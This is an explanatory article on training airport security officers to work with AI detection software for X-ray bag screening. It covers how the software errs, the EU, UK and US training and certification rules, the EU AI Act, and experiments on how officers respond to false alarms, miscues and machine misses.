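# Training Security Officers to Work with AI Detection Systems

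## How AI-assisted screening works and what the officer does

Airport security officers, called screeners in most of the research, inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags for guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. Software now inspects many of the same images and marks areas that may contain one. An officer then decides what happens to the bag, or a fixed rule determines it. Officers who work with the software must still be able to recognise a weapon in an X-ray image. They also need to know what the software can find, how often it errs, and what local procedure lets them do about an alarm.

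The amount of judgement left to the officer varies a good deal between airports, and sometimes between lanes at the same airport. The differences are easiest to see by following one bag.

### One bag through the checkpoint

A belt carries the bag through a scanner. Older scanners show the bag from one side only, newer ones add a second view, and the newest use computed tomography (CT) to produce a three-dimensional image that the officer can turn, according to CASRA, a security research centre in Zurich. When TSA (2021), the American agency responsible for airport screening, ordered more than 300 CT units for its checkpoints, it said that algorithms look for explosives in the scan and the officer rotates the image on three axes to identify any threat.

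*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that the colours in X-ray images of bags are artificial. Very light regions appear white, denser regions appear darker and more saturated, and regions that no X-rays penetrate appear black. The colours also roughly indicate which of three categories a material belongs to. Bags have no standard layout, so an officer has few expectations about where anything should lie, unlike a radiologist, who knows roughly where a lung should be.

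If the software finds a match in the scan, it draws a frame around it. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, simulated this with 112 working officers from an international airport. The officers saw each bag in two views about 90 degrees apart, with a red frame around any area that might hold explosives, and had 15 seconds to click "OK" or "NOT OK".

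At a real checkpoint, a bag that fails this inspection goes to a secondary search, where another officer tests it for traces of explosive or opens it by hand. Under European rules, an officer who cannot tell from the image whether a bag contains a prohibited article must reject the bag or have it screened again until satisfied.

### Explosives software and prohibited-items software

Two kinds of program may analyze the image. An explosives detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB) marks areas that may contain explosive, and an automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS) marks items such as guns and knives. According to CASRA, the first detects explosives by their material, while the second detects guns and knives by their shape.

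European law makes the same distinction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires explosives detection equipment to raise an alarm on specified quantities of explosive or chemical material, whatever its shape, position or orientation. The equipment must also raise an alarm when an item in the bag prevents it from detecting such material. An EDSCB alarm can therefore mean either that the framed area may contain explosives or that an item prevented the equipment from checking it. An officer who sees nothing suspicious inside the frame cannot conclude from this that the alarm is false. The requirements for APIDS are much briefer. The software must detect prohibited items and indicate them by an alarm, to one of three standards whose details the European Commission keeps in a separate decision.

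Neither program raises an alarm for items it was not designed to detect. An EDSCB may leave a bag that contains a knife unmarked, and an APIDS may do the same for a bag that contains explosives or any other item its developers did not include. Officers need to be taught this because an unmarked image looks the same whether the software searched for an item and found nothing or never searched for it.

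Alarms can also affect the officer's search for items the software is not designed to detect. In the 2025 experiment, the simulated EDSCB detected only explosives. Officers missed more knives when its frame wrongly marked a harmless area elsewhere in the same image, which researchers call a miscue.

Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB) have also changed the officer's task indirectly. European rules let passengers leave laptops and other electronics in their bags where an airport uses sufficiently advanced EDSCB. This makes queues move faster but gives the officer a more crowded image to read.

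### A hundred bags

Suppose an EDSCB scans 100 bags, of which 4 contain explosives and the rest are harmless. The prevalence, or share of bags that contain a prohibited item, is 4%. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, describe real prevalence as extremely low and add that airports artificially raise it to about 2–4%. Airports do this with covert tests and with threat image projection (TIP), which inserts stored images of prohibited items into live X-ray images.

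In this example, the software detects 75% of the items it should detect (its hit rate) and raises an alarm on 12.5% of harmless bags (its false alarm rate). Both rates fall within the ranges that Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger give for advanced two-view EDSCB, which are 75–90% for hits and 6–20% for false alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag contains explosive | 3 (hits) | 1 (machine miss) | 4 |
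| Harmless bag | 12 (false alarms) | 84 | 96 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The software is right about 87 of the 100 bags, but 12 of its 15 alarms are false because so many of the bags are harmless. The share of alarms that are correct, here 3 in 15, is called the positive predictive value. One bag in the "no alarm" column contains explosive. This is a machine miss, which means the system raised no alarm on an item it is designed to detect. A knife in one of the other 84 bags without an alarm would not count as a machine miss, because an EDSCB is not designed to detect knives.

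Regulators use the same two rates. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes American detection standards as a list of items that a technology must detect, a minimum detection rate and a maximum error rate.

Compliance means that the officer acts on an alarm as if it were correct, and reliance means that the officer treats the absence of an alarm as a sign that the bag is harmless. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger measure compliance as the share of images with an alarm on which the officer reports a prohibited item, whether or not the alarm is right, and reliance as the share of images without one that the officer passes.

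The table shows that compliance and reliance are less intuitive measures than their names suggest. An officer with perfect judgement would act on the 3 correct alarms and dismiss the other 12, for a compliance of 20%. An officer who sent every alarmed bag to a search would have a compliance of 100% and find the same 3 bombs. A compliance figure alone therefore can't prove that an officer is skilled or negligent. Reliance is even harder to interpret, because catching the machine's miss changes it by little more than a percentage point. An officer who spots the miss and passes the other 84 unmarked bags has a reliance of 98.8%, while an officer who lets the bomb through has a reliance of 100%.

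### Three working arrangements

What the officer contributes to these hundred bags depends on the arrangement under which the checkpoint runs.

Under on-screen alarm resolution, the officer looks at the marked image and decides whether the alarm is right. CASRA's newsletter *Science & Security* (2019) describes this as judging whether the highlighted area is harmless or might contain explosive material or a bomb. At the same time, the officer searches the rest of the image, and every unmarked image, for anything the software does not look for or has missed. Of the three arrangements, this one is the most demanding for the officer. It can save the checkpoint up to 12 needless searches in our hundred bags, but it also allows the officer to dismiss a correct alarm. If he dismisses one of the 3 hits and overlooks the bomb the software missed, he and the software together find 2 of the 4 bombs,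 one fewer than the software found alone.

Under automated decision, every bag that triggers an alarm goes to a further search, whatever the officer thinks of the image. All 15 alarmed bags are searched, so the software's 75% detection rate means that at least 3 of the 4 bombs reach the search table, and the officer may spot the fourth. Where the software is an EDSCB, officers still inspect images for guns, knives and other items, and may notice an explosive that it has missed, but they cannot overrule an alarm. The officer at the search table has more to do, and the arrangement works only as well as that search.

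Experimental evidence favours automated decision over on-screen resolution for detecting explosives. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) compared both with screening without any software. Automated decision gave the best detection by officer and machine together, with slightly higher false alarm rates that they judged acceptable in operation. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger also recommended automated decision after testing 100 officers. Some of these officers had to find bombs inside electronic devices left in passengers' bags, and they ignored many correct alarms. Some countries still use on-screen resolution because of cost. With a false alarm rate of 20%, the upper end of the published range, automated decision would send one harmless bag in five to a search.

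Image on alarm only, also known as alarm-only screening, relies most on the software. The officer sees an image only if the software has raised an alarm on it, and decides whether it really shows a prohibited item. In the example, the officer would look at 15 images, plus any that an APIDS flagged, and about 85 bags would continue without anyone viewing their images. The software's hit rate is close to an upper limit on the share of prohibited items detected at this stage, because the officer can't correct a miss unless a false alarm elsewhere in the bag brings up the image. Items that neither program is designed to detect also go uninspected at this stage, so the choice of what the software looks for matters more than under the other arrangements.

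A toolkit from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, notes that explosives detection already clears some hold bags without an officer seeing the image, and that this can change the officer's role. Doing the same for cabin bags became practical only once software could look for weapons as well as explosives. In 2022, CASRA's newsletter still described this as a future possibility for at least some cabin bags.

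European law permits all three arrangements, but under different conditions. Under the 2023 wording, an officer must view every image from ordinary X-ray equipment. With explosives detection equipment, either an officer views the image or APIDS analyses it, and the second option makes "image on alarm only" lawful. An explosives alarm requires further screening by another method, which amounts to "automated decision". Officers may resolve such an alarm to their own satisfaction only on equipment that the airport installed before 1 July 2023 and uses without APIDS, and any article they cannot identify still requires another method. The officer resolves alarms from APIDS.

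An officer at a lane with both programs may therefore dismiss a knife alarm but not an explosives alarm. Read literally, the rules also mean that an airport that adds APIDS to an older scanner can no longer resolve its explosives alarms on screen. The European Commission (2026) amended the parent regulation again in March, including points on the acceptance of air cargo, so anyone who writes procedures or course material should start from the consolidated text.

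Screening at the entrances of schools, shops and venues divides the work in much the same way. A walk-through weapons detector raises an alert on a person or a bag, and a guard carries out a second check. Vendors now sell equipment for the second check too. SecurityInfoWatch's *Secondary Screening WDS Aims to Streamline Post-Alert Security Workflows at Entry Points* (2026) covers an imaging radar that Athena Security launched in June for this purpose. Video gun detection searches camera footage for a visible firearm and sends the suspect frame to a person, who confirms or rejects it. This is close to "image on alarm only", since nobody watches every frame from every camera. The terms "hit", "miss" and "false alarm" have the same meanings for these tools.

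### Where deployment stands

EDSCB is well established, while APIDS is new. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) runs a common evaluation programme for security equipment and publishes the results. Its July 2026 list of approved EDSCB fills 32 pages, while its APIDS list of 28 July 2026 has two entries, both at Standard 1. SeeTrue's software for two Analogic and Rapiscan CT scanners dates from 7 January, and Smiths Detection's software for its own CT scanner dates from 10 April.

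ECAC ties each approval to particular versions of the algorithm and particular trays. Its list of approved products does not give hit rates or false alarm rates, so a trainer can learn from it that a product passed, but not how often officers should expect the product to be wrong.

SeeTrue (2026) says that using its APIDS with an approved EDSCB makes "image on alarm only" screening possible. Passenger Terminal Today reports that the Smiths approval also covers alarm-only workflows, in which operators can bypass routine image review. The Netherlands approved the Smiths algorithm in October 2024 (Bielby, 2024, *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection's automated detection algorithm*). Germany certified iCMORE APIDS in autumn 2025, based on the European standard and additional national requirements (Dharma, 2025, *German FPTC approves iCMORE APIDS for use at airport security checkpoints*). Italy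 followed in July 2026 (Passenger Terminal Today, *Smiths Detection wins ENAC certification for APIDS on Hi-Scan 6040 CTiX*).

The largest documented installation is at Frankfurt. In *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, which Passenger Terminal Today dates to 22 January 2026, the airport's operator, Fraport, announced that APIDS was running on more than 50 CT scanners across all terminals. Fraport calls this a first in Europe, but SeeTrue had written two weeks earlier that partner airports were already using its certified algorithm for image on alarm only, so the scale of the rollout is a safer claim than its being first. Fraport also stresses that security staff make the final decision. It does not state whether they still view every image or only those with an alarm, which is the most important detail for the officer's job and for any training course.

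In the United States, image on alarm only is still being tested. SeeTrue (2026) announced on 16 June that TSA and a Department of Homeland Security laboratory had demonstrated its software at checkpoints in Nashville as part of a field assessment. This followed laboratory tests and an earlier demonstration at Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas. The announcement is the vendor's own account and gives no detection figures, error rates or bag counts, so it is evidence of little beyond the fact that the trial took place.

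Canada's screening authority, CATSA, is at an earlier stage. Its *Beyond the Checkpoint* describes preliminary tests of the same mode at CATSA's own test facility and reports that CATSA is working with the transport ministry towards an airport trial. China's *Research and Application of Advanced Technical Means* (2025), a paper for a conference of aviation directors, reports a pilot of AI detection in X-ray images and a national system for testing such algorithms, which was still being built.

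Research on officers has not kept pace with these approvals. The experiments by Hättenschwiler, Huegli and their colleagues all concern explosives alarms, which mark a material that the officer may not be able to identify by eye. Officers can often check a frame around a knife by looking, so their compliance and reliance may well differ. In June 2025 CASRA announced an eye-tracking experiment on this question, which measures how long officers fixate on threats with and without APIDS. It promised to share the findings once it had analysed the data.

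## What the law requires officers to be taught

European law now allows software to analyse images of cabin bags that no officer views, but the rules on training officers have changed far less than the rules on equipment. Training rules mostly set a legal minimum, such as a list of subjects, a number of hours or a test. Officers need more specific skills, because they have to judge alarms and keep searching images that have no alarm.

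A course can meet the legal minimum and still leave officers poorly prepared to work with AI detection systems. The published EU and UK training rules do not mention false alarms, machine misses or over-reliance by name, and neither do the training provisions of the main American statute. The closest EU and UK requirement is that officers know the limitations of their equipment. The EU's AI Act does mention over-reliance, but it applies to airport equipment only indirectly.

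### The European list of competencies

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) contains the detailed EU rules on airport security, and Chapter 11 of its annex covers recruitment and training. Under point 11.2.3.1, everyone who screens passengers, cabin bags or hold bags must acquire five competencies:

- an understanding of how the checkpoint and the screening process work
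- knowledge of how people may conceal prohibited articles
- the ability to respond appropriately to the detection of a prohibited article
- knowledge of the capabilities and limitations of the equipment or screening methods in use
- knowledge of emergency procedures

Other competencies depend on the officer's tasks. An officer at an X-ray screen must be able to operate the equipment and interpret its images correctly, and an officer at the search table must be able to search a bag by hand.

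The fourth item is the obvious place to teach machine error, but it requires only knowledge, while elsewhere in the same list the regulation requires an ability. The difference matters because an officer who knows that an EDSCB is not designed to detect knives may still overlook a knife in an unmarked image.

The requirement to interpret images correctly may also cover the frames drawn by the software, since these are arguably part of the image that the equipment produces. The wording allows this reading but does not require it. Under this reading, correct interpretation includes working out what a frame means and whether it marks the right area, so a course that never showed a false alarm or a miscue would fall short.

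The law provides a weaker basis for teaching officers about over-reliance on alarms. Basic training, which officers take before job-specific training, must cover how human behaviour and responses can affect security performance. Over-reliance fits that description, but so do fatigue, boredom and pressure from a long queue, so a course could meet the requirement by covering those without mentioning alarms.

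The published regulation requires initial training to include theoretical, practical and on-the-job elements, but sets no number of hours. Officers must complete the training before they work unsupervised. A national authority must specify or approve the content of each course before anyone teaches it, so it has a good deal of power over how much officers learn about the software. One authority could require practice with wrong alarms in any course for APIDS lanes, while another could approve a course that predates the software.

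Supervisors must have the same competencies as the officers they supervise, and must also be able to mentor them and train them on the job. Security managers must also know the capabilities and limitations of the equipment. These requirements are easy to overlook when planning a course, but they matter because a supervisor who notices that an officer dismisses nearly every alarm can do little about it without knowing how often the alarms are correct, and supervisors are well placed to notice.

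### Recurrent image training

Officers who operate X-ray or explosives detection equipment must also keep up their image recognition skills after initial training. Point 11.4.1 allows two forms of training for this.

Each officer must complete at least 6 hours of image recognition training and testing in every six-month period, in a classroom or at a computer. The training must either draw unpredictably on a library of at least 1,000 images showing at least 250 different threat articles in various orientations, or combine the TIP images that officers most often miss with images of recently captured threat articles. Under the second option, no officer may train on the same material twice within three years.

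Alternatively, officers can train at work through TIP. The image library must then be larger, with at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 threat articles, and officers must spend at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. There is no separate minimum number of training hours.

These figures all concern the number and variety of threats. None requires harmless bags with false alarms, or images in which the software has missed an item or marked the wrong area. A trainer could meet them all using images without any alarm frames. Such training is still useful, because an officer who can't recognise a weapon unaided can't correct the software when it misses one. But it gives no practice in deciding what to do about an alarm.

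TIP has a related gap because its feedback covers the officer's performance but not whether the detection software was right about the same bag. The system must show a message after the officer reports a projected item, misses one, or reports something when the system has projected nothing.

The published TIP rules also don't specify whether the detection software should raise an alarm on a projected item, and the choice could affect what officers learn. If the software raised an alarm on every projected bomb, an officer could do well by waiting for the alarm, and would have some reason to believe that bags without one are harmless. If it never did, officers would practise finding items unaided, but TIP would never test how they respond to a correct alarm. A mixture would be closer to the real task. The Commission keeps further TIP requirements in an unpublished decision, which may specify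 what the software should do.

"Image on alarm only" creates a further difficulty because the TIP rule counts hours spent with the equipment, not images viewed. In the earlier example, explosives alarms would bring up only about 15 images in 100. Unless the airport sends an officer images from several lanes, an hour at the screen provides much less practice than when every image appeared. The officer could therefore meet the one-third rule while seeing far fewer bags than its drafters probably had in mind.

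Every six months, officers must receive an evaluation of their performance, and the results must be used to adapt further training to their weaknesses (point 11.4.2). These evaluations are a promising way to address over-reliance on the detection system. If an airport logged alarms alongside officers' decisions, it could see whether an officer misses more items in unmarked images than in marked ones, and train the officer accordingly. The rule permits but does not require this analysis.

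### Certification since January 2026

The tests that officers must pass have changed more than the training. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) rewrote the certification rules from 1 January 2026, including those for officers who operate X-ray or explosives detection equipment.

| | Tests in the earlier rules | Tests since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial certification | Standardised image interpretation test | Theory test or panel interview; practical test; standardised image interpretation test |
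| Recertification, at least every 3 years | Standardised image interpretation test; evaluation of performance at work | Theory test or panel interview; evaluation of performance at work or practical test; standardised image interpretation test |

The theory test or interview must be thorough enough to assess the knowledge the officer's functions require. The image test must include images of varying difficulty and cover every category of prohibited article relevant to those functions. An officer who handles APIDS alarms must therefore still be able to recognise guns and knives. The rules do not require the test images to include alarms, whether correct or false.

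Officers already have to know the limitations of equipment, so a theory test could include questions about machine error. Examiners could ask what an unmarked image means at a lane that has an EDSCB but no APIDS, or why most alarms can be false even when the software is usually right.

The practical test provides a stronger legal argument for teaching machine error. It must assess the competencies an officer needs for the assigned functions, and the European Commission's 2023 amendment requires every APIDS alarm to be resolved to the officer's satisfaction. Deciding whether the software is right is therefore part of the job at an APIDS lane, and a practical test with no false alarms would not assess it. An authority might reply that the assigned function is to screen cabin baggage, and that any realistic bag is enough to test it. The regulation does not specify how finely an authority must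 divide an officer's functions, so both positions seem defensible.

Where officers are not allowed to dismiss explosives alarms, they should be tested differently, on whether they send the bag for further screening even when its contents look harmless.

The 2025 amendment also affects who can examine officers. National authorities must standardise certification within their countries, and a training institute that certifies officers on an authority's behalf must be independent of the companies that employ them and the instructors who teach them. As an exception, an authority may let a certified instructor conduct the practical test if the authority has approved the procedure and content, evaluates the results itself and carries out regular quality control. This could help with new software, since the instructor who teaches a particular APIDS may be one of the few people who know how it behaves.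 However, the instructor conducting the test may also be one who left machine error out of the course.

Officers who don't complete recertification within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, lose their authorisation to do the work. Trainers therefore have a strong reason to concentrate on what the test covers, and a subject left out of it may get less attention.

Under the same amendment, employers should preferably spread recurrent image training and testing evenly over each six-month period, and otherwise hold them at the end of it.

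### Why APIDS has no training rule of its own

The 2023 amendment did not introduce training for APIDS, although it was the natural occasion to do so because it set the current conditions for using the software. Its only change to Chapter 11 concerned which instructors need certification. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) changed the chapter only by deleting a paragraph from the point on background checks for recruits, so it added no APIDS training either. In late July 2026, the EU's legal database still gave the version of 22 March 2026, the date this amendment took effect, as the current consolidated text.

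EU law permits APIDS for cabin baggage only in combination with explosives detection equipment, so officers at these lanes already fall under the rules for operators of that equipment. They need the image test, recurrent training and recertification every three years. The published rules include no training content specific to APIDS.

Some training requirements may not be public. The European Commission explained in the 2015 regulation that it adopts measures containing sensitive security information in a separate, unpublished decision addressed to member states. That decision could in principle contain instructions that affect training, and so could national programmes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008), the parent law on aviation security, allows member states to apply stricter measures, and authorities share the relevant parts of their national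 programmes only with operators that need to know them. Course designers should ask the national authority about both the decision and the national programme.

Passenger Terminal Today's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* reports that Germany's interior ministry and federal police defined the software certification requirements that made the Frankfurt installation possible. The article gives no training requirements for officers.

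EU law treats machine error mainly as an equipment problem. The 2025 amendment requires an acceptance test when an airport installs security equipment, followed by routine tests frequent enough to reveal a malfunction or a decline in detection reasonably promptly. If the Commission receives information that approved equipment does not meet its standard, it can suspend the "EU Stamp", the mark of EU approval. An airport may continue to use such equipment with compensatory measures where appropriate. These provisions do not expressly require anyone to tell officers what has gone wrong or how to adjust their search.

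Software updates raise a similar problem. The EU's database of approved equipment records the detection algorithm and, if necessary, the version of the operating concept, but Chapter 11 does not link training to either. Its clearest rule on updating skills requires training in new or extended competencies as needed, so that staff promptly learn of new threats and legal requirements, categories that do not cover a new algorithm. Read literally, the rule also excludes operators of X-ray and explosives detection equipment, whose recurrent training falls under the image recognition rules.

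Handlers of explosives detection dogs also have to interpret the response of a detector that can be wrong. Under the 2026 amendment, the handler must complete a theoretical exam, the dog must complete an odour recognition test, and an authority must approve the two as a team. The team then needs at least 4 hours of recurrent training in any six-week period, unless the dog practises on all the listed materials at least weekly. This is roughly 17 hours over six months, compared with 6 hours of classroom or computer training for an officer at an X-ray screen.

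The hours are not directly comparable, since dogs need practice for reasons that software doesn't. It is more relevant that a dog and its handler are approved as a team. The published rules require separate assessments for software and officers, an approval for one and a certificate for the other, and neither shows how well a particular officer detects items with particular software. The experiments described earlier suggest that the two together can perform worse than their separate results would predict, because officers dismiss some correct alarms.

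European authorities have begun to discuss the problem. At a February meeting, ECAC's Training Task Force considered research into possible side effects of errors by automated alarms meant to help officers (ECAC, 2026). Members also discussed staff turnover, how officers adapt to new screening techniques when airports introduce new technology, and maintaining hand-search and image-recognition skills.

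The task force plans seven new or revised guidance documents in 2026. The announcement lists two subjects, training in using liquids screening equipment and practical and theoretical tests for certification. Given the new EU tests, the guidance on certification would be a convenient place to introduce the subject of machine error. ECAC has not announced that it will do so, and considering research on a subject does not commit it to writing guidance.

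### The United Kingdom and the international standard

The United Kingdom kept the 2015 regulation when it left the EU and now amends its own version. The UK text as of September 2025, which did not yet include some amendments, lists the same relevant competencies as the EU version. As in the EU, British officers who operate X-ray equipment must know its capabilities and limitations, recertify at least every three years, and either complete 6 hours of image training in each six-month period or train through TIP.

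The 2025 EU amendment does not apply in Britain. The UK text requires the image interpretation test for both initial certification and recertification, and recertification also requires an evaluation of operational performance. The text does not separately list a theory or practical test. However, certification must still confirm that an officer has completed the relevant training and can perform the assigned functions to an acceptable level, so the authority can require more than the image test.

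Both sets of rules rest on Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, which contains ICAO's international standards for aviation security. It requires states to certify screeners under their national programmes so that they meet performance standards consistently and reliably. The requirement concerns results, and each state decides what the training contains. A state could fairly conclude that officers who work with alarms need to learn when alarms are wrong in order to perform reliably, but this is not explicit in the standard.

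### Hours and tests in the United States

Section 44935 of Title 49 of the United States Code requires a new officer to complete 40 hours of classroom instruction, or a programme that brings officers to an equivalent level of proficiency. The officer must then complete 60 hours of on-the-job instruction and pass an examination on it.

The statute's 100-hour minimum is clearer than anything in the published EU rules on initial training, but it does not reserve any of those hours for false alarms or machine misses. TSA could spend a day or a few minutes on them and still meet the requirement.

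A less conspicuous American provision may matter more for AI. It bars officers from using a screening device until they have been trained on it and passed a test of its use. Chapter 11 of the EU regulation has no equally direct rule. An officer who moves from a two-view X-ray scanner to a CT scanner clearly needs new training under this provision. The wording is less clear about whether officers need it when TSA adds detection software to a scanner they already use, as in the SeeTrue trial in Nashville. The machine may look the same, but the officer's task has changed, particularly if images without an alarm no longer appear, so the provision's purpose favours new training.

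The statute also requires a yearly evaluation of every officer. To keep the job, an officer must still meet the qualifications, have a satisfactory record of performance and attention to duty, and demonstrate the knowledge and skills needed to screen courteously, vigilantly and effectively. TSA must also test officers during operations. The requirement to screen vigilantly is close to the concern about complacency, which means checking the machine's work less than its error rate warrants. The statute does not connect the two or say how to measure complacency.

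Some American airports use private contractors for screening, under TSA's supervision. Federal law requires those contractors to employ only people who meet the requirements for federal screening staff, so the basic training obligations also apply to contract screeners.

### What the AI Act adds for airports

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has provisions on staff knowledge, system design and the people who oversee systems that appear to fit the officer's situation very well.

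Article 4 originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures towards a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The EU rewrote it in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, so a course should not rely on the 2024 wording.

Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, and decide to disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy justifies. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For an airport, this would be close to a direct duty to train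 officers to work with an APIDS.

Under the Omnibus, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For airport screening equipment, whether those duties apply at all matters more than when they start.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the amended Article 2(2) exempts certain high-risk systems from most of the Act. These systems are related to products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include Regulation 300/2008. Only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to them, apart from some conditional provisions on supervised test environments. Articles 4, 14 and 26 therefore do not apply directly to an APIDS or an AI-based EDSCB that is high-risk under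 Article 6(1).

Some of these requirements still have an indirect effect through Article 102 of the AI Act, which added a paragraph to Article 4(3) of Regulation 300/2008. Under that paragraph, the Commission must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act when it adopts detailed measures on technical specifications, approval and use of security equipment that involves AI. That section includes Article 14 but not Articles 4 or 26.

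| AI Act provision | Applies directly to high-risk airport security equipment | Must be taken into account under Regulation 300/2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy of staff | No | No |
| Article 14, design for human oversight, including awareness of automation bias | No | Yes, in measures on equipment |
| Article 26, trained and competent people to oversee the system | No | No |

Oddly, the requirement to design equipment with automation bias in mind can enter aviation law, but the requirement to train the people who use it has no such route. The added paragraph covers equipment specifications, approval and use, while Regulation 300/2008 lists staff training as a separate subject. Article 14 applies only as something the Commission must take into account when it writes equipment rules, so an airport cannot simply read it as a new training duty.

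The word "use" may cover some training requirements, since procedures for using an APIDS might well specify what officers must know before they resolve its alarms. Article 14 would then be relevant to those procedures. The Commission could also add a competence on machine error to Chapter 11 without relying on the AI Act, because it already has the power to set training requirements. The consolidated text with the new paragraph is dated 2 August 2026, after the Commission adopted the February amendment, so there has been little time to see how the Commission will interpret the paragraph.

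Whether airport software is high-risk under Article 6(1) is less settled than the table suggests. The 2024 version of the article covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the laws in Annex I, if those laws require a third party to assess the product. Under the amended Act, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Software that detects bombs and guns easily fits that definition. EU aviation rules also list APIDS among the equipment and software that generally needs an EU Stamp before installation. This requirement resembles a third-party assessment.

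Regulation 300/2008 is, however, a law about airport security rather than an ordinary product law, and member states may use their own national approval mechanisms. Someone could therefore argue that a particular system does not meet the conditions of Article 6(1). The exclusion in Article 2(2) would then no longer cover that system, and the general duty on AI literacy could apply in whatever form the 2026 amendment gives it. Articles 14 and 26 would still apply only if the system were high-risk on some other ground. On this argument, an airport could have a literacy duty for software outside the high-risk category but not for software inside it, which is a reason to doubt that the legislators intended this result.

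The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Ordinary passenger screening takes place under common EU rules for civil aviation, often with private staff, so the "exclusively" condition is hard to meet. A state might have a better case for excluding a system that its security services operate for their own purposes.

Regulation 300/2008 does not apply at a stadium or a school, so the operator of a weapons detector there cannot rely on the aviation exclusion. The operator has to check the AI literacy rules and, if the system is high-risk on some other ground, the human oversight duties.

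## Machine errors and how an officer can recognise them

European and British rules require officers to know the limitations of their equipment, but they don't list those limitations. An officer at the screen should be ready for four: a machine miss, a false alarm, a miscue, and the absence of an alarm for an item the software isn't designed to detect. These are hard to tell apart because the officer usually sees only an image with a frame or an image without one.

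| Display | What the bag contains | Name |
|---|---|---|
| No frame | Nothing prohibited | Correct result |
| No frame | An item the software should detect | Machine miss |
| No frame | A prohibited item outside the software's remit | No alarm, outside remit |
| Frame | A prohibited item inside the frame | Hit |
| Frame | Nothing prohibited | False alarm |
| Frame | A prohibited item, but elsewhere in the image | Miscue |

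The table includes an unmarked knife at a lane with only an EDSCB because the officer has to find a prohibited item in an unmarked image, as with a machine miss, even though the software has not failed.

### An experiment with all four cases

Huegli and colleagues included all four cases in their 2025 experiment. They analysed results from 99 of the 112 officers, excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six with incomplete trials.

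Each officer judged 534 images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The simulated EDSCB framed 48 of the 64 bombs, a hit rate of 75%. It also produced 32 wrong frames, a false alarm rate of about 7% on the images without a bomb. The researchers assigned officers at random to three groups, which differed only in where those 32 wrong frames appeared.

| Group | Wrong frames on harmless bags | Wrong frames on bags with a gun or knife | Guns and knives without any frame |
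|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 64 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Mixed | 16 | 16 | 48 |

Before the test, the researchers told officers the software's hit rate and false alarm rate. They explained that a frame could be correct, could mark a harmless bag, or could mark a harmless area while a gun or knife lay elsewhere (a miscue), but they did not say what share of the wrong frames were miscues. Officers then practised on 66 images with the same kinds of error as the test and received feedback after each one.

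None of the published training rules requires preparation like this. Every officer received the same preparation, so the experiment can't show what effect it had. Officers also got little practice with miscues. The practice set contained only four guns and four knives, so if the proportion of wrong frames was the same as in the test, officers in the miscue group saw about four miscues beforehand and those in the mixed group about two.

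### Machine misses

When the software misses an item, the image looks like any other unmarked image, and the only clue is the item itself. Officers therefore need to make a habit of searching every unmarked image as thoroughly as they would at a lane without software.

The officers in the experiment did this well. They found 93% of the bombs in the false-alarm group, 92% in the miscue group and 90% in the mixed group, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Since the software framed only 75% of the bombs, the officers must have found at least 60 to 72% of the unmarked ones, depending on the group, even if they accepted every correct alarm.

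Officers may perform worse at a real checkpoint. In the study, about one image in eight contained a bomb, which gave officers good reason to keep looking, and they knew that the software would miss a quarter of the bombs. Huegli and colleagues acknowledge that officers might detect a smaller share of the bombs if bombs were rarer.

Software could offer a better clue by displaying a confidence level with each result. Zhou (2026) tried this in a simulation of subway screening, described in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*. At the highest of three accuracy levels, the system was designed to show "Possible safe" on nine images in every hundred, two of which would contain a prohibited item. It would show "Safe" on another 57, one of which would contain an item. At these rates, an officer short of time would know to recheck the "Possible safe" bags before the "Safe" ones.

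At that accuracy level, participants performed worse with graded messages than with plain "Danger" and "Safe" messages, and worse than the software alone. But only 18 graduate students took part, six at each accuracy level, so the result justifies little more than testing graded messages before installing them.

Zhou also included an "image on alarm only" mode, which hid every image on which the software had found nothing. (Zhou calls this "automated decision", which means something else in the airport research.) Even at 90% accuracy, about three in 30 prohibited items would be in hidden images. Officers can't find these through better search habits because they never see the images.

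### Items outside the software's remit

Before looking at an image, the officer needs to know what the software at that lane can detect. An officer who moves from a lane with APIDS to one with only an EDSCB may see the same unmarked image at both and need to interpret it differently, because only the APIDS lane's software screens for weapons.

The wording on the screen can make this harder. A message such as "Safe" at an EDSCB lane would refer only to explosives, and an officer who took it literally would have no reason to look for a knife. A trainer could counter this by showing officers an unmarked image and asking which items the software has checked for and which they must still look for themselves.

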